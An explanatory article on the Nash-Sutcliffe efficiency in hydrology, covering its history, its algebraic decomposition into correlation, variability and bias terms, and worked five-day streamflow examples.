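# How the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency splits into bias, variability and correlation, and why it is hard to read as one skill score

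## The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency and the statistics it is built from

The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is a score for how closely a series of simulated or forecast values matches the observations. Hydrologists use it mostly for river flow. A rainfall-runoff model uses the weather over a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, to estimate the flow for each day, and a gauge on the river measures the actual flow. The NSE compares the model's squared error with the squared error from using the average observed flow as the estimate for every day. A perfect simulation has an NSE of 1, and a simulation no better than the average has an NSE of 0.

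Nash and Sutcliffe introduced the score in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I* (1970), and it is still in use. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum, lists it as one of the field's two standard scores. The other is the Kling-Gupta efficiency, a later score that combines correlation, spread and volume differently.

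### From squared error to a score

Take five days of flow on a small river, in cubic metres per second:

| Day | Observed | Simulated | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2.6 |

The figure in the bottom right corner is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between simulated values s and observed values o:

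MSE = Σ(s − o)² / n = 13/5 = 2.6

Squaring removes the sign of each error and gives large errors disproportionate weight. The error on day 1 is three times as large as any other and contributes nine of the thirteen units of squared error. In this example it falls on the day with the lowest flow, but on real rivers the largest errors tend to occur during floods, because higher flows leave room for larger errors. High-flow errors therefore have a strong influence on the NSE, as *RiverFormer* (2026), a study of streamflow forecasting, notes.

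By itself an MSE of 2.6 says little. Its square root, 1.6 m³/s, is a serious error on a stream that runs between 2 and 10 and a trifle on the Danube. Measures that rest on squared error make proper sense only beside a reference value, as Schaefli and Gupta (2007) argued, and a skill score supplies one. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* and the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* give the same general formula:

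skill score = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A skill score measures a forecast's improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The baseline is a simple forecast that takes little skill to make. For a measure such as the MSE, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, the score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error.

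The NSE takes the observed mean as its baseline. The MSE of that baseline is the average squared distance of the observations from their own mean, which is simply their variance, σo². In the example the squared distances from 6 are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, so the variance is 40/5 = 8, and

NSE = 1 − MSE/σo² = 1 − 2.6/8 = 0.675

Both averages, and the standard deviations below, divide by n. A spreadsheet variance function that divides by n − 1 will give a variance of 10 and lead to an incorrect score of 0.74.

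The simulation's squared error is 67.5% lower than that of a constant prediction of 6 m³/s. This does not mean that the simulation is 67.5% accurate, or that its typical error is 67.5% smaller. The root-mean-square error is 43% smaller, at 1.61 m³/s compared with 2.83 m³/s for the constant prediction.

The NSE has a maximum of 1, which it reaches only when every simulated value equals the observed one. It has no minimum, because errors can grow without limit. A negative value means that the observed mean would have predicted the flows better than the model did, but the model can still get a good deal right. Suppose a second model reproduced the five observed flows exactly except that it ran 3 m³/s too high each day. It would match every rise in flow, but its MSE would be 9 and its NSE −0.125.

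Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, set out two properties of the NSE. Multiplying the observed and simulated series by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so the flows can be in cubic metres or cubic feet. The observations must also vary, because a constant series would make the denominator zero. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) points out that, on a single record, the variance of the observations is the same for every model, so the NSE ranks simulations exactly as the MSE does.

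That convenience is lost when comparing rivers, because the variance differs between them. Williams (2025) objected that the NSE confounds a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow, and proposed replacing it with plain error measures such as the root mean squared error. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, replied that those measures confound the two as well. The reply seems right on that point, since errors can be larger on a flashy river whether or not the measure divides by the river's variance.

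### Where the score came from

Nash and Sutcliffe were after something fairly modest. Many groups were building models of the runoff process in the 1960s, and Nash and Sutcliffe complained that the published results did not always allow a reader to judge one model against another. They also wanted to take the subjectivity out of fitting. An automatic search for the best parameters needs a number to improve, and they borrowed one from linear regression, the sum of squared differences between computed and observed discharge, which they called F². The same sum taken about the observed mean, F0², was the "no model" value. The efficiency of a model was then the "proportion of the initial variance accounted for":

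R² = (F0² − F²) / F0²

This is the NSE with sums in place of averages, which gives the same value because the n cancels. In the five-day example F0² is 40 and F² is 13, so the result is again (40 − 13)/40 = 0.675. Nash and Sutcliffe chose the symbol R² only by analogy with regression, but it is confusing because it also stands for the squared correlation. For the five days the squared correlation is 0.900, well above the NSE.

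Nash and Sutcliffe used the efficiency, which they called R², to guide model building. The modeller starts with a simple model, optimises its parameters and measures R², then adds a part, such as a snowmelt routine, and measures R² again. They judged the new part by the share of the remaining variance that it removed, (R2² − R1²)/(1 − R1²), where 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If a snowmelt routine raised the example's score from 0.675 to 0.74, it would have removed 0.065/0.325, or a fifth, of the remaining variance. They also wanted a significance test, but saw no easy way to count the degrees of freedom when a part of the model affects only a few events in the record.

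The NSE began as a guide for building models and became the usual score for finished ones, partly for social reasons. *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (Melsen, Puy and colleagues, 2025) traces this change to a committee that recommended the NSE and two other measures in 1990. Of those three measures, the NSE was the only one that a leading developer of the popular river-basin model SWAT took up. Melsen and colleagues conclude that the score owes its position more to tradition than to any demonstrated technical superiority. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of its quality, though this history does not show that the NSE is a bad score.

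Weather forecasters came to the same quantity by way of skill scores. Murphy (1988) defined several, all resting on the MSE, with different climatological averages as the baseline, and Richling and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, describe the mean-squared-error skill score as a common way to check a forecast that gives a single value. An older name is "reduction of variance". *Common verification methods*, a chapter on the checking of weather forecasts, has the formula under that name and allows either the mean of the sample or the long-term climate mean as the baseline. With the sample mean it is the NSE exactly. The chapter prefers the climate mean for a practical reason: a forecaster could have issued it on the day, whereas nobody can work out the mean of a sample until the last observation is in. (Hydrologists have a different complaint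 about the observed mean, that it is too easy to beat on a river with strong seasons.)

The same chapter gives ten maximum-temperature forecasts with an MSE of 10 square degrees. The observed temperatures have a variance of 50.8 square degrees, so the reduction of variance against the sample mean is 0.80, which a hydrologist would report as the NSE.

### Calibration and evaluation

Hydrologists compute the NSE in both calibration and evaluation. In calibration, a search procedure varies the model's parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold and how fast it drains, and keeps the values that give the highest score against observations. In evaluation, hydrologists keep those parameters fixed and score the model on data they did not use for fitting. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, calibrated a simple rainfall-runoff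 model to daily flows in a number of Austrian basins and then evaluated it on an independent period.

A calibration score shows how closely the model can fit the record it was calibrated on, and an evaluation score shows whether that fit holds in other years. The two scores also have different denominators, because each period has its own mean and variance, so a drop from calibration to evaluation may not be entirely due to the model.

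Calibrating a model with the NSE builds whatever the formula favours into the parameters. For a single record, the parameters that give the highest NSE also give the lowest MSE, so any quirk of squared error affects the fitted model. The NSE does not test a model's internal workings during either calibration or evaluation. *HydroTuring* notes, following earlier work by the hydrologist Keith Beven, that models with different internal water budgets can have the same NSE.

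### Correlation, spread and volume

A hydrologist comparing a simulated flow series with the observed one usually wants the simulated flow to rise and fall at the right times, vary as much as the observed flow, and carry the right amount of water. Gupta and colleagues measure each of these with a statistic, and give two versions of the one for the amount of water. The symbols μs and σs are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values, and μo and σo are those of the observed values.

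| Statistic | Formula | Ideal value | Five-day example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | covariance of s and o / (σs σo) | 1 | 0.949 |
| Variability ratio, α | σs / σo | 1 | 0.632 |
| Normalised bias, βn | (μs − μo) / σo | 0 | 0.354 |
| Bias ratio, β | μs / μo | 1 | 1.167 |

The correlation r is the Pearson coefficient, and for a river it reflects timing and shape. If the simulated flood peaks a day late or drains away too slowly, r falls. It does not fall if the whole series is too high by a constant amount, or if every swing is too small by the same factor, because r measures only how close the points of a scatter plot lie to some straight line. The model that ran 3 m³/s too high every day has a correlation of exactly 1. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by weather forecasters, warns that a forecast with large errors can still correlate well with the observations.

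The variability ratio α is the standard deviation of the simulated flows divided by that of the observed flows. In the example these are 1.79 and 2.83 m³/s, so the simulation varies about its mean only 63% as much as the river does. In the table of days, the observed flow ranges from 2 to 10 m³/s and the simulated flow from 5 to 9. Hydrologists often examine spread with the flow duration curve, which plots the flows in order of size and shows how much of the time the river exceeds each flow. Neither the curve nor α depends on the order of the days, so shuffling the simulated series would leave both unchanged but sharply lower r.

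The last two statistics both concern the total volume of water, and they are easy to confuse. The simulated mean is 7 and the observed mean 6. As a ratio, β, that is 1.167, or 17% too much water, which over five days comes to 432,000 cubic metres that never flowed down the river. The normalised bias βn takes the same surplus of 1 m³/s and divides it by the observed standard deviation, giving 0.354. The two are connected by

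βn = (β − 1) × μo/σo

so the same percentage error in volume gives a different βn on different rivers. A 10% surplus is a βn of 0.2 where the standard deviation is half the mean flow, and 0.05 where it is twice the mean flow.

β is the more natural measure for anyone managing a reservoir, but it needs a quantity with a true zero. The ten temperature forecasts have a β of 1.06 in degrees Celsius and 1.003 in kelvin, even though the errors are the same. βn avoids this problem, and it is the version that appears when the NSE is split into its components. None of β, βn and α depends on the order of the values. *Common verification methods* notes that swapping the winter and summer temperature forecasts would not change the bias for the year.

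These statistics show that the five-day simulation follows the river's rises and falls closely, but its swings are too small and it carries a sixth too much water. From the NSE of 0.675 alone, a reader can tell that the MSE was 0.325 of the observed variance, but not what went wrong.

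## The algebra: two ways to split the score into three terms

The NSE depends only on the correlation r, the variability ratio α and the normalised bias βn. Weather forecasters and hydrologists have written the formula for it in different ways. Every version gives the same NSE, but the share of the error attributed to poor correlation changes from one to another.

### From squared error to three statistics

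Each day's error has a part that stays the same all through the record and a part that changes. The constant part is the difference between the two means. The changing part is the difference between the simulated flow's departure from its own mean and the observed flow's departure from its own mean:

s − o = (μs − μo) + [(s − μs) − (o − μo)]

In the five-day example the constant part is 1, and taking it from the daily errors leaves 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2.

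Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of the constant part, the square of the changing part, and twice their product. The product averages to zero over the record because departures from a mean always average to zero. The MSE is therefore the squared difference of the means plus the average square of the changing part, or 1 + 1.6 in the example.

The changing part can be expanded in the same way. The two squares average to the variances, σs² and σo², and (s − μs)(o − μo) averages to the covariance, which is rσsσo. So

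MSE = (μs − μo)² + σs² + σo² − 2rσsσo

For the five days this is 1 + 3.2 + 8 − 9.6 = 2.6, as before.

Dividing by σo² turns each term into one of the dimensionless statistics:

MSE/σo² = βn² + α² + 1 − 2αr

The left-hand side is 1 − NSE, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous call the Nash-Sutcliffe loss. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the form that Gupta and colleagues published in 2009:

NSE = 2αr − α² − βn²

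Murphy (1988) had already split the score differently, for weather forecasts:

NSE = r² − (r − α)² − βn²

The two forms are equal for any pair of series. The squared bracket in Murphy's form expands to r² − 2αr + α², and subtracting this from r² leaves 2αr − α², the first two terms of Gupta's form. In the example, Gupta's form gives 1.200 − 0.400 − 0.125 and Murphy's gives 0.900 − 0.100 − 0.125, both of which equal 0.675.

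Gupta's form does not quite separate correlation, spread and bias, even though it has one letter for each, because α appears in two of the terms and is multiplied by r in the first. That first term can also exceed 1, as it does here, so it doesn't work as a score on its own. Murphy's first term contains only the correlation and can never exceed 1, but r appears again in the second term.

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, applied Murphy's split to the anomaly correlation, a measure that weather modellers use for departures from the normal climate. Węglarczyk (1998) brought the split to hydrology in a paper on how the field's quality measures depend on one another. Gupta and colleagues credit both Murphy and Węglarczyk with the earlier split, and remark that people who report several measures together do not always realise that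 the measures are mathematically related.

### Conditional bias

Murphy called the last term, βn², the unconditional bias. It is the cost of having the wrong overall mean. The middle term, (r − α)², is the conditional bias, and its meaning is harder to see from the formula. It concerns errors that depend on how high the simulated value is. Grouping the five days by simulated flow shows the effect:

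| Simulated flow | Observed flows on those days | Average observed flow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 and 10 | 9 |

When the model gives 5 m³/s, the river averages 3 m³/s, and when the model gives 9 m³/s, the river averages 9 m³/s. The simulation is therefore too high at the low end and correct on average at the high end. Each extra 1 m³/s in the simulation corresponds to an extra 1.5 m³/s in the river, on average.

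That 1.5 is the slope of the regression line of the observed flows on the simulated flows, the straight line that best predicts the observed flow from the simulated one. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor:

slope of observed on simulated = rσsσo/σs² = r/α

In the example this is 0.949/0.632 = 1.5. Murphy's middle term is the squared distance of this slope from 1, weighted by α²:

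(r − α)² = α²(r/α − 1)²

or 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. It vanishes when the slope is exactly 1, which happens when α equals r. (For a given correlation, this is also the value of α that makes the NSE as high as it can be.)

Economists had worked this out almost twenty years before Murphy. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, split the mean squared error of business forecasts into a mean component, a slope component and a residual component. With b for the slope of observed on forecast values, their formula is

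MSE = (μs − μo)² + (1 − b)²σs² + (1 − r²)σo²

Dividing by σo² and putting r/α for b gives Murphy's terms. Mincer and Zarnowitz described the mean and slope components as errors that a forecaster could remove in two steps. The forecaster first shifts all the forecasts by the average error, and then stretches or shrinks them about their mean until the slope is 1. Applied to the five days, the correction goes as follows:

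| Day | Observed | Simulated | After shifting the mean | After correcting the slope as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| MSE | | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| NSE | | 0.675 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

The shift raises the NSE by 0.125, the unconditional bias, and the stretch raises it by another 0.100, the conditional bias. The NSE then equals r², 0.900, which is why r² is the simulation's potential skill. Days 2 and 4 were exactly right after the shift, and the stretch puts each of them off by 1 m³/s. It still reduces the total squared error, because it halves the errors of 2 m³/s on days 1 and 5.

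Potential skill is easy to overstate because the correction uses the observed flows, so the 0.900 is available only in hindsight. Mincer and Zarnowitz expected such a correction to improve future forecasts only if the forecasting method and the process behind the series stayed much the same. The correction is also a straight line, and in the example the three group averages happen to lie exactly on it. If a model were too low at both extremes and too high in the middle, its error would be just as systematic, but a straight line would miss much of it, and the missed part would lower the correlation.

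Mincer and Zarnowitz also used the components to show how forecasts could be improved. They compared several sets of forecasts of gross national product for 1953 to 1963. One set was on average 10.8 billion dollars too low, and its mean component made up 39% of its MSE, so its forecasters needed to raise all their forecasts. Another had nearly the right average but varied too much, and its slope component made up 55% of its MSE, so its forecasters needed to make their forecasts less extreme. Some of this could be chance, because even a forecast with no underlying fault will have a slightly wrong mean and slope in a sample of only eleven years. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore tested both for significance.

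### The other regression line

The slope r/α comes from predicting the observed flow from the simulated flow. Mincer and Zarnowitz chose that direction because a forecast exists before the outcome does and its purpose is to predict it. One can equally regress the simulated flows on the observed flows, and the line is different:

slope of simulated on observed = rσsσo/σo² = rα

For the five days this is 0.6, so the simulation rises by 0.6 m³/s for each extra 1 m³/s in the river. The product of the two slopes is (r/α) × (rα) = r², or 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Unless r is 1, at least one slope differs from the ideal value of 1.

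Gupta and colleagues regard both directions as valid but suited to different purposes. A forecaster who has a simulated flow and wants to know what the river will do on average needs r/α. Someone worried about floods needs rα, because they start from the observed flow and ask, in the paper's words, "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?"

Their example is the Pitten River, one of their Austrian basins, with the model calibrated to the NSE. The correlation was 0.86 and the variability ratio 0.90. The slope of observed on simulated flow was 0.96, close to ideal, and the conditional bias lowered the NSE by less than 0.002. But the slope of simulated on observed flow was only 0.77, and the model tended to underestimate observed flows above 10 m³/s. Both results are possible because, on days when the model simulated about 10 m³/s, a few observed flows were far higher and a larger number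 were slightly lower, so the differences cancelled in the average.

Murphy's conditional bias term is conditional only on the simulated value, which its name makes easy to forget. If the term is near zero, a flood forecaster can conclude that the model's high flows are right on average, but not that the model reproduces the river's high flows.

### The additive form

Gupta and colleagues also wrote the MSE as a sum of three errors. The starting point is again σs² + σo² − 2rσsσo, the part of the MSE that remains after the means. Since σs² + σo² equals (σs − σo)² + 2σsσo, collecting the terms that contain σsσo gives

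MSE = 2σsσo(1 − r) + (σs − σo)² + (μs − μo)²

The first term is zero when the correlation is perfect, the second when the spread is right, and the third when the mean is right. None can be negative, so each can be written as a percentage of the total. For the five days, the terms are 0.52, 1.08 and 1.00, in squared flow units.

This form also predates its use in hydrology. Kobayashi and Salam (2000) proposed it for crop models nine years earlier, in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*. The R package metrica computes the three shares and also lists them as Theil's partial inequalities, named after the economist whose work Mincer and Zarnowitz built on.

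Multiplying the terms of Murphy's split by the observed variance of 8 puts them in the same units for comparison. The skill lost to imperfect correlation, 1 − r² = 0.100, becomes 0.80. In these units, the conditional bias is also 0.80 and the unconditional bias is 1.00.

| Split | Correlation | Spread or slope | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 0.80 (31%) | 0.80 (31%) | 1.00 (38%) |
| Additive | 0.52 (20%) | 1.08 (42%) | 1.00 (38%) |

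The error from the mean is the same in both splits, because it separates from the rest in the first step of the derivation and neither split changes it afterwards. For the same simulation, Murphy's split divides the remaining 1.6 equally between correlation and slope, while the additive form attributes twice as much to spread as to correlation. A modeller who read only the additive row would probably look for whatever is damping the simulated flow, while one who read only Murphy's row would have no such clear direction.

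### Why correlation's share changes

As a fraction of the observed variance, Murphy's correlation term is 1 − r², or (1 − r)(1 + r), and the additive one is 2α(1 − r), which is Murphy's multiplied by 2α/(1 + r). The two are equal when α = (1 + r)/2, which is slightly below 1 for a good simulation. The additive form gives correlation a smaller share than Murphy's does when α is below that value, and a larger share when α is above it.

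One of the forecasts in Mincer and Zarnowitz shows the effect in the opposite direction from the five-day example. This forecast of business spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962 varied more than the spending did, with a standard deviation of 5.2 billion dollars against 3.8 billion. Mincer and Zarnowitz put 52% of its MSE in the residual component, which is Murphy's correlation term, and 44% in the slope. Applying the additive form to their figures raises correlation's share to more than three-quarters and leaves about a fifth for spread. An analyst would see two faults of similar size with the first split, but would conclude from the additive form that the forecast mostly had the ups and downs in the wrong places.

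This happens because the term 2σsσo(1 − r) includes σs, so a weak correlation adds less error when the simulation varies little. The additive term measures that error at the simulation's present spread, whereas Murphy's term measures the error that would remain after the best linear correction and so does not depend on the present spread.

The additive terms are therefore a poor guide to how much correcting one error would reduce the MSE. Suppose a modeller stretched the five simulated flows about their mean until they varied as much as the observed flows, and changed nothing else. The spread term would fall from 1.08 to zero, but the correlation term would rise from 0.52 to 0.82 because σs had grown, so the MSE would fall by only 0.78. Each of Murphy's bias terms, by contrast, equals the reduction in MSE that its own correction achieves.

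The label "random error", which metrica's documentation attaches to the additive correlation term, is misleading for the same reason. If the model halved all its swings, the "random error" would halve to 0.26 while the correlation stayed at 0.949 and the total MSE nearly doubled, to 5.0. A simulation does not become less random by becoming flatter. (The same documentation gives the spread term as the product of the two standard deviations. For the five days that would be 5.06, about twice the whole MSE. The correct expression is the square of their difference.)

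### Choosing a split

Crop modellers have argued over which split to use. Kobayashi and Salam preferred the additive form because it needs no regression. Regressing measured on simulated values assumes a straight-line relation between them, which they thought was neither guaranteed nor needed to compare the two. When they reanalysed published comparisons, their components identified the cases with large errors, whereas correlation and regression tended to highlight cases with a low correlation or a regression line far from the line of equality. Gauch, Hwang and Fick (2003), in *Model evaluation by comparison of model-based predictions and measured values*, agreed that the usual regression tests are only indirectly related to how well a model predicts. They nevertheless returned to a split into squared bias, slope and lack of correlation, which are Murphy's terms under other names. They argued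 that this split was better because its parts have a clear geometric meaning and relate directly to the regression line.

The objection about straight lines is probably weaker than it looks, because Murphy's formula is an identity and holds for any data, however curved the scatter plot. A curved relation affects only what the slope means, and the correlation coefficient in the additive form is also a straight-line measure. The better argument for the additive form is that it shows whether the simulated flow varies as much as the river, which hydrologists often want to know. Murphy's split does not show this, because its middle term is zero when α equals r, not when α equals 1. Murphy's split is more useful to a forecaster who can adjust the output before issuing it, and software for that purpose follows it. For example, climpred, a package for verifying climate forecasts, has a function for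 Murphy's skill score and separate functions for the conditional and unconditional bias.

The choice is wider than these two. Murphy (1996), in *GENERAL DECOMPOSITIONS OF MSE-BASED SKILL SCORES*, derived two splits for each of several skill scores, one conditioning on the forecasts and one conditioning on the observations. A straight-line version of the second kind uses the slope of simulated on observed:

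MSE = (μs − μo)² + (1 − rα)²σo² + (1 − r²)σs²

For the five days, this gives 1.00 for the mean, 1.28 for the slope and 0.32 for the scatter about the line. Imperfect correlation now accounts for 12% of the total, compared with 20% in the additive form and 31% in Murphy's.

In *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) treat the variety as an advantage. They applied several splits to three streamflow models at 1,021 gauges in the United States, and argue that simple components such as "season" and "variability" can combine into more specific ones such as "seasonal variability". HyTEST, a collection of code for evaluating hydrological models, includes their split into bias, distribution and sequence. The distribution part compares the two series after sorting each by size, and the sequence part is the error from having the flows in the wrong order. In the five-day example,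 the model never gives a wetter day less flow than a drier one, so sorting changes nothing. The distribution part is 1.6 and the sequence part is zero, although the correlation is below 1.

A percentage for "timing error" or "correlation error" therefore means little unless its author names the split behind it.

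## The algebra: how the terms interact and what one value can hide

Suppose a hydrologist has a simulation with the right mean flow and a correlation of 0.8 with the observations, and can change only the size of its swings. With βn at zero the NSE is 2αr − α², which gives these scores:

| α | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |

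The NSE is highest when the simulated flow varies 20% less than the observed flow. Matching the observed variability lowers the score to 0.60, the same score the simulation would get if it varied 40% less than the observed flow.

### The best-scoring spread

Murphy's split explains the pattern because, for a fixed positive r, changing α affects only the conditional bias, (r − α)². The NSE therefore peaks at α = r, where it equals r² if the mean is also right, and falls off equally on either side. Unless the simulation correlates perfectly with the observations, r is below 1, so the NSE is highest when the simulated flow varies less than the observed flow. Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, derives the same optimum and adds that when the correlation is zero or negative, the best α is zero, which means a constant simulated flow.

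With the correct mean and spread, the formula reduces to

NSE = 2r − 1

so a simulation that reproduces both exactly still needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the observed mean. A river's own record, put in random order, has a perfect mean, a perfect spread and a perfect flow duration curve. Its correlation with the original record averages zero, and its NSE averages −1. Each wrongly placed peak costs the score twice, once on the day when the flood should have occurred and again on the day when the simulation puts it.

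The 0.5 threshold applies only at α = 1. More generally, an unbiased simulation beats the observed mean when α is less than 2r. Koutsoyiannis compared annual precipitation from 37 climate models with a reconstruction of the weather from 1940 to 2023. The correlation averaged 0.31 for the northern hemisphere, so a typical model would have needed less than 62% of the real year-to-year variability to score above zero, even with its bias removed. Most of the models scored below zero on that basis. (Climate modellers do not expect such simulations to reproduce individual years, so a low annual correlation is less damning than it would be for a river model driven by measured rainfall. The models' large biases are harder to excuse.)

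Because r and α interact, the NSE can fall when every component improves. Gupta and colleagues found this in three of their Austrian basins when they compared calibration to the NSE with calibration to the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which is highest at α = 1. These are the results for the Zaya River:

| Calibrated to | r | α | β | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Kling-Gupta efficiency | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 | 0.452 |

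The second calibration has a better correlation, a better spread and almost exactly the right volume of water. Its potential skill, r², is higher, at 0.537 against 0.510. But its α is further from r, so the conditional bias grows from 0.025 to 0.086, which more than cancels the gain. A modeller who saw only the two NSE values would choose the first calibration, although it is worse in correlation, spread and volume.

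### Four forecasts that score 0.60

Very different errors can also produce the same score. Each of these four forecasts for the five-day river has an MSE of 3.2 and therefore an NSE of 0.60:

| Day | Observed | Misordered | Averaged | Too wet | Damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
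| 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11.8 | 7.5 |

Their components have little in common:

| Forecast | r | α | βn | NSE after the best linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misordered | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Averaged | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Too wet | 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 1 |
| Damped | 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 1 |

The misordered forecast contains the right flows but swaps two pairs of days. It would be good enough for an engineer who only needs to know how often the river exceeds 8 m³/s, but not for someone deciding when to open a sluice gate. A linear correction can improve it only slightly. Shrinking its deviations from the mean by a fifth raises the NSE by 0.04, but makes its spread, which was correct, too small.

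The averaged forecast is right on average for every value it gives. When it gives 4 m³/s, the river carries 2 or 6, and when it gives 6, the river carries 4 or 8. The errors arise because the forecast gives the same value on days with different flows. Adding a constant to the forecast or rescaling it cannot separate those days, so only a better model or better data would help.

The other two forecasts are perfectly correlated with the observed flow and are easy to correct. The too-wet forecast is 1.8 m³/s too high every day, a surplus of 30%, and subtracting that amount makes it perfect. The damped forecast has every rise and fall at the right time but at only 37% of its true size, so multiplying its departures from the mean by 2.7 corrects it. Like any linear correction, both can be calculated only after the flows have been observed.

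A real model's structure and input data limit the combinations of r and α it can produce, but the range can still be wide. Gupta and colleagues ran a simple model of the Leaf River in Mississippi with randomly chosen parameters, and the results covered a large part of the possible range of r and α.

Hydrologists often cite parameter sets with the same NSE as evidence of equifinality, the idea that many different parameter sets can fit a record equally well. Gupta and colleagues objected that simulations with identical scores may be easy to tell apart by their components, as the four forecasts are. Equal NSE values are therefore poor evidence for equifinality. The objection doesn't refute the idea itself, since two parameter sets could have the same r, α and β as well.

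### The changing weight of bias

An error in volume lowers the NSE by βn². In terms of the bias ratio, this loss is

βn² = (β − 1)² / (σo/μo)²

The same percentage error therefore costs much more on a steady river than on a flashy one:

| σo/μo | Loss from a 10% volume error | Volume error that costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.111 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.010 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 63% |

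A ratio of standard deviation to mean flow of 0.3 might belong to a river fed mostly by groundwater, and a ratio of 2 to a stream that nearly dries up between storms. A 10% error in mean flow lowers the NSE 44 times as much on the steady river as on the flashy stream. On the flashy stream, a model could overestimate mean flow by 63% and lower the NSE by only 0.10, a difference that many readers would attribute to the quality of the rain gauges. Gupta and colleagues warn that calibrating to the NSE may leave large volume errors in such basins. The weight on bias also changes between wet and dry years on the same river, so the same percentage error can lower the NSE more in one period than in another.

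The low weight matters more when one parameter controls both volume and spread. Suppose a model has the right mean and spread and a correlation of 0.8, and the modeller can only multiply all its flows by a constant, as a correction to the rainfall might roughly do. Writing C for σo/μo, the multiplier with the highest NSE is

(1 + rC²) / (1 + C²)

On the steady river this is 0.98, so the modeller would remove less than 2% of the water. On the flashy stream it is 0.84, and removing 16% of the water raises the NSE from 0.60 to 0.63, because the smaller swings raise the score more than the missing volume lowers it. The simulation with too little water therefore gets a higher NSE than the one with exactly the right amount, even though the formula has a separate term for volume error.

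### Is α = r a defect?

Gupta and colleagues regard the optimum at α = r as a serious problem with the NSE. There, the slope of the regression of simulated on observed flow, rα, equals r². With a correlation of 0.8 the slope is 0.64, so when the river is 10 m³/s above its mean, the simulation is on average only 6.4 m³/s above its own mean. The simulation therefore underestimates high flows and overestimates low ones. In Gupta and colleagues' calibrations, simulated flows varied less than observed flows, as expected.

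They considered correcting the score by stretching the observations about their mean by a factor of 1/r before computing the squared errors. The formula then becomes

corrected NSE = r²(2α − α² − βn²)

which peaks at α = 1 for a given positive correlation. They chose to treat correlation, variability and bias as separate criteria instead, and this led to the Kling-Gupta efficiency.

The case for α = r comes from forecasting theory. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a score consistent for a statistic, such as the mean or the median, if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that statistic of the outcomes they think possible. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median, which can be very different from the mean when the outcomes are skewed.

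The mean in question is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes that remain possible given what the forecaster knows. It must vary less than the outcomes do, because averaging removes whatever the forecaster cannot foresee. The relation α = r follows in a few steps. If s is the conditional mean, the unforeseen part, o − s, has no correlation with s, since otherwise the forecaster could have used s to predict some of it. The covariance of s and o is therefore just the variance of s. Dividing by σsσo gives

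r = σs²/(σsσo) = σs/σo = α

Forecasting the average can give a smaller squared error than making forecasts that vary as realistically as the river. On day 1 the forecaster knows only that the flow will be 2 or 6 m³/s, with equal chances. A forecast of 4 is certain to be wrong by 2, a squared error of 4. Picking 2 or 6 at random would make the forecasts vary as much as the river, but half of them would be wrong by 4, so the expected squared error would be 8, twice that of forecasting 4.

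Gneiting's example is a simulated asset price that changes violently from day to day. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process behind the price and always forecasts its true conditional mean. Another, the "pessimist", always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a lower mean squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher mean absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster needs to know either the score or the statistic to forecast in advance, and that the two must match.

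The figures in Gneiting's example imply that the prices have a variance of about 6.7, so the statistician's NSE is only about 0.24 and the forecasts vary about half as much as the prices. Nobody with the same information could expect to do better. A low NSE and a small α can therefore come from an unpredictable process as well as from a bad model.

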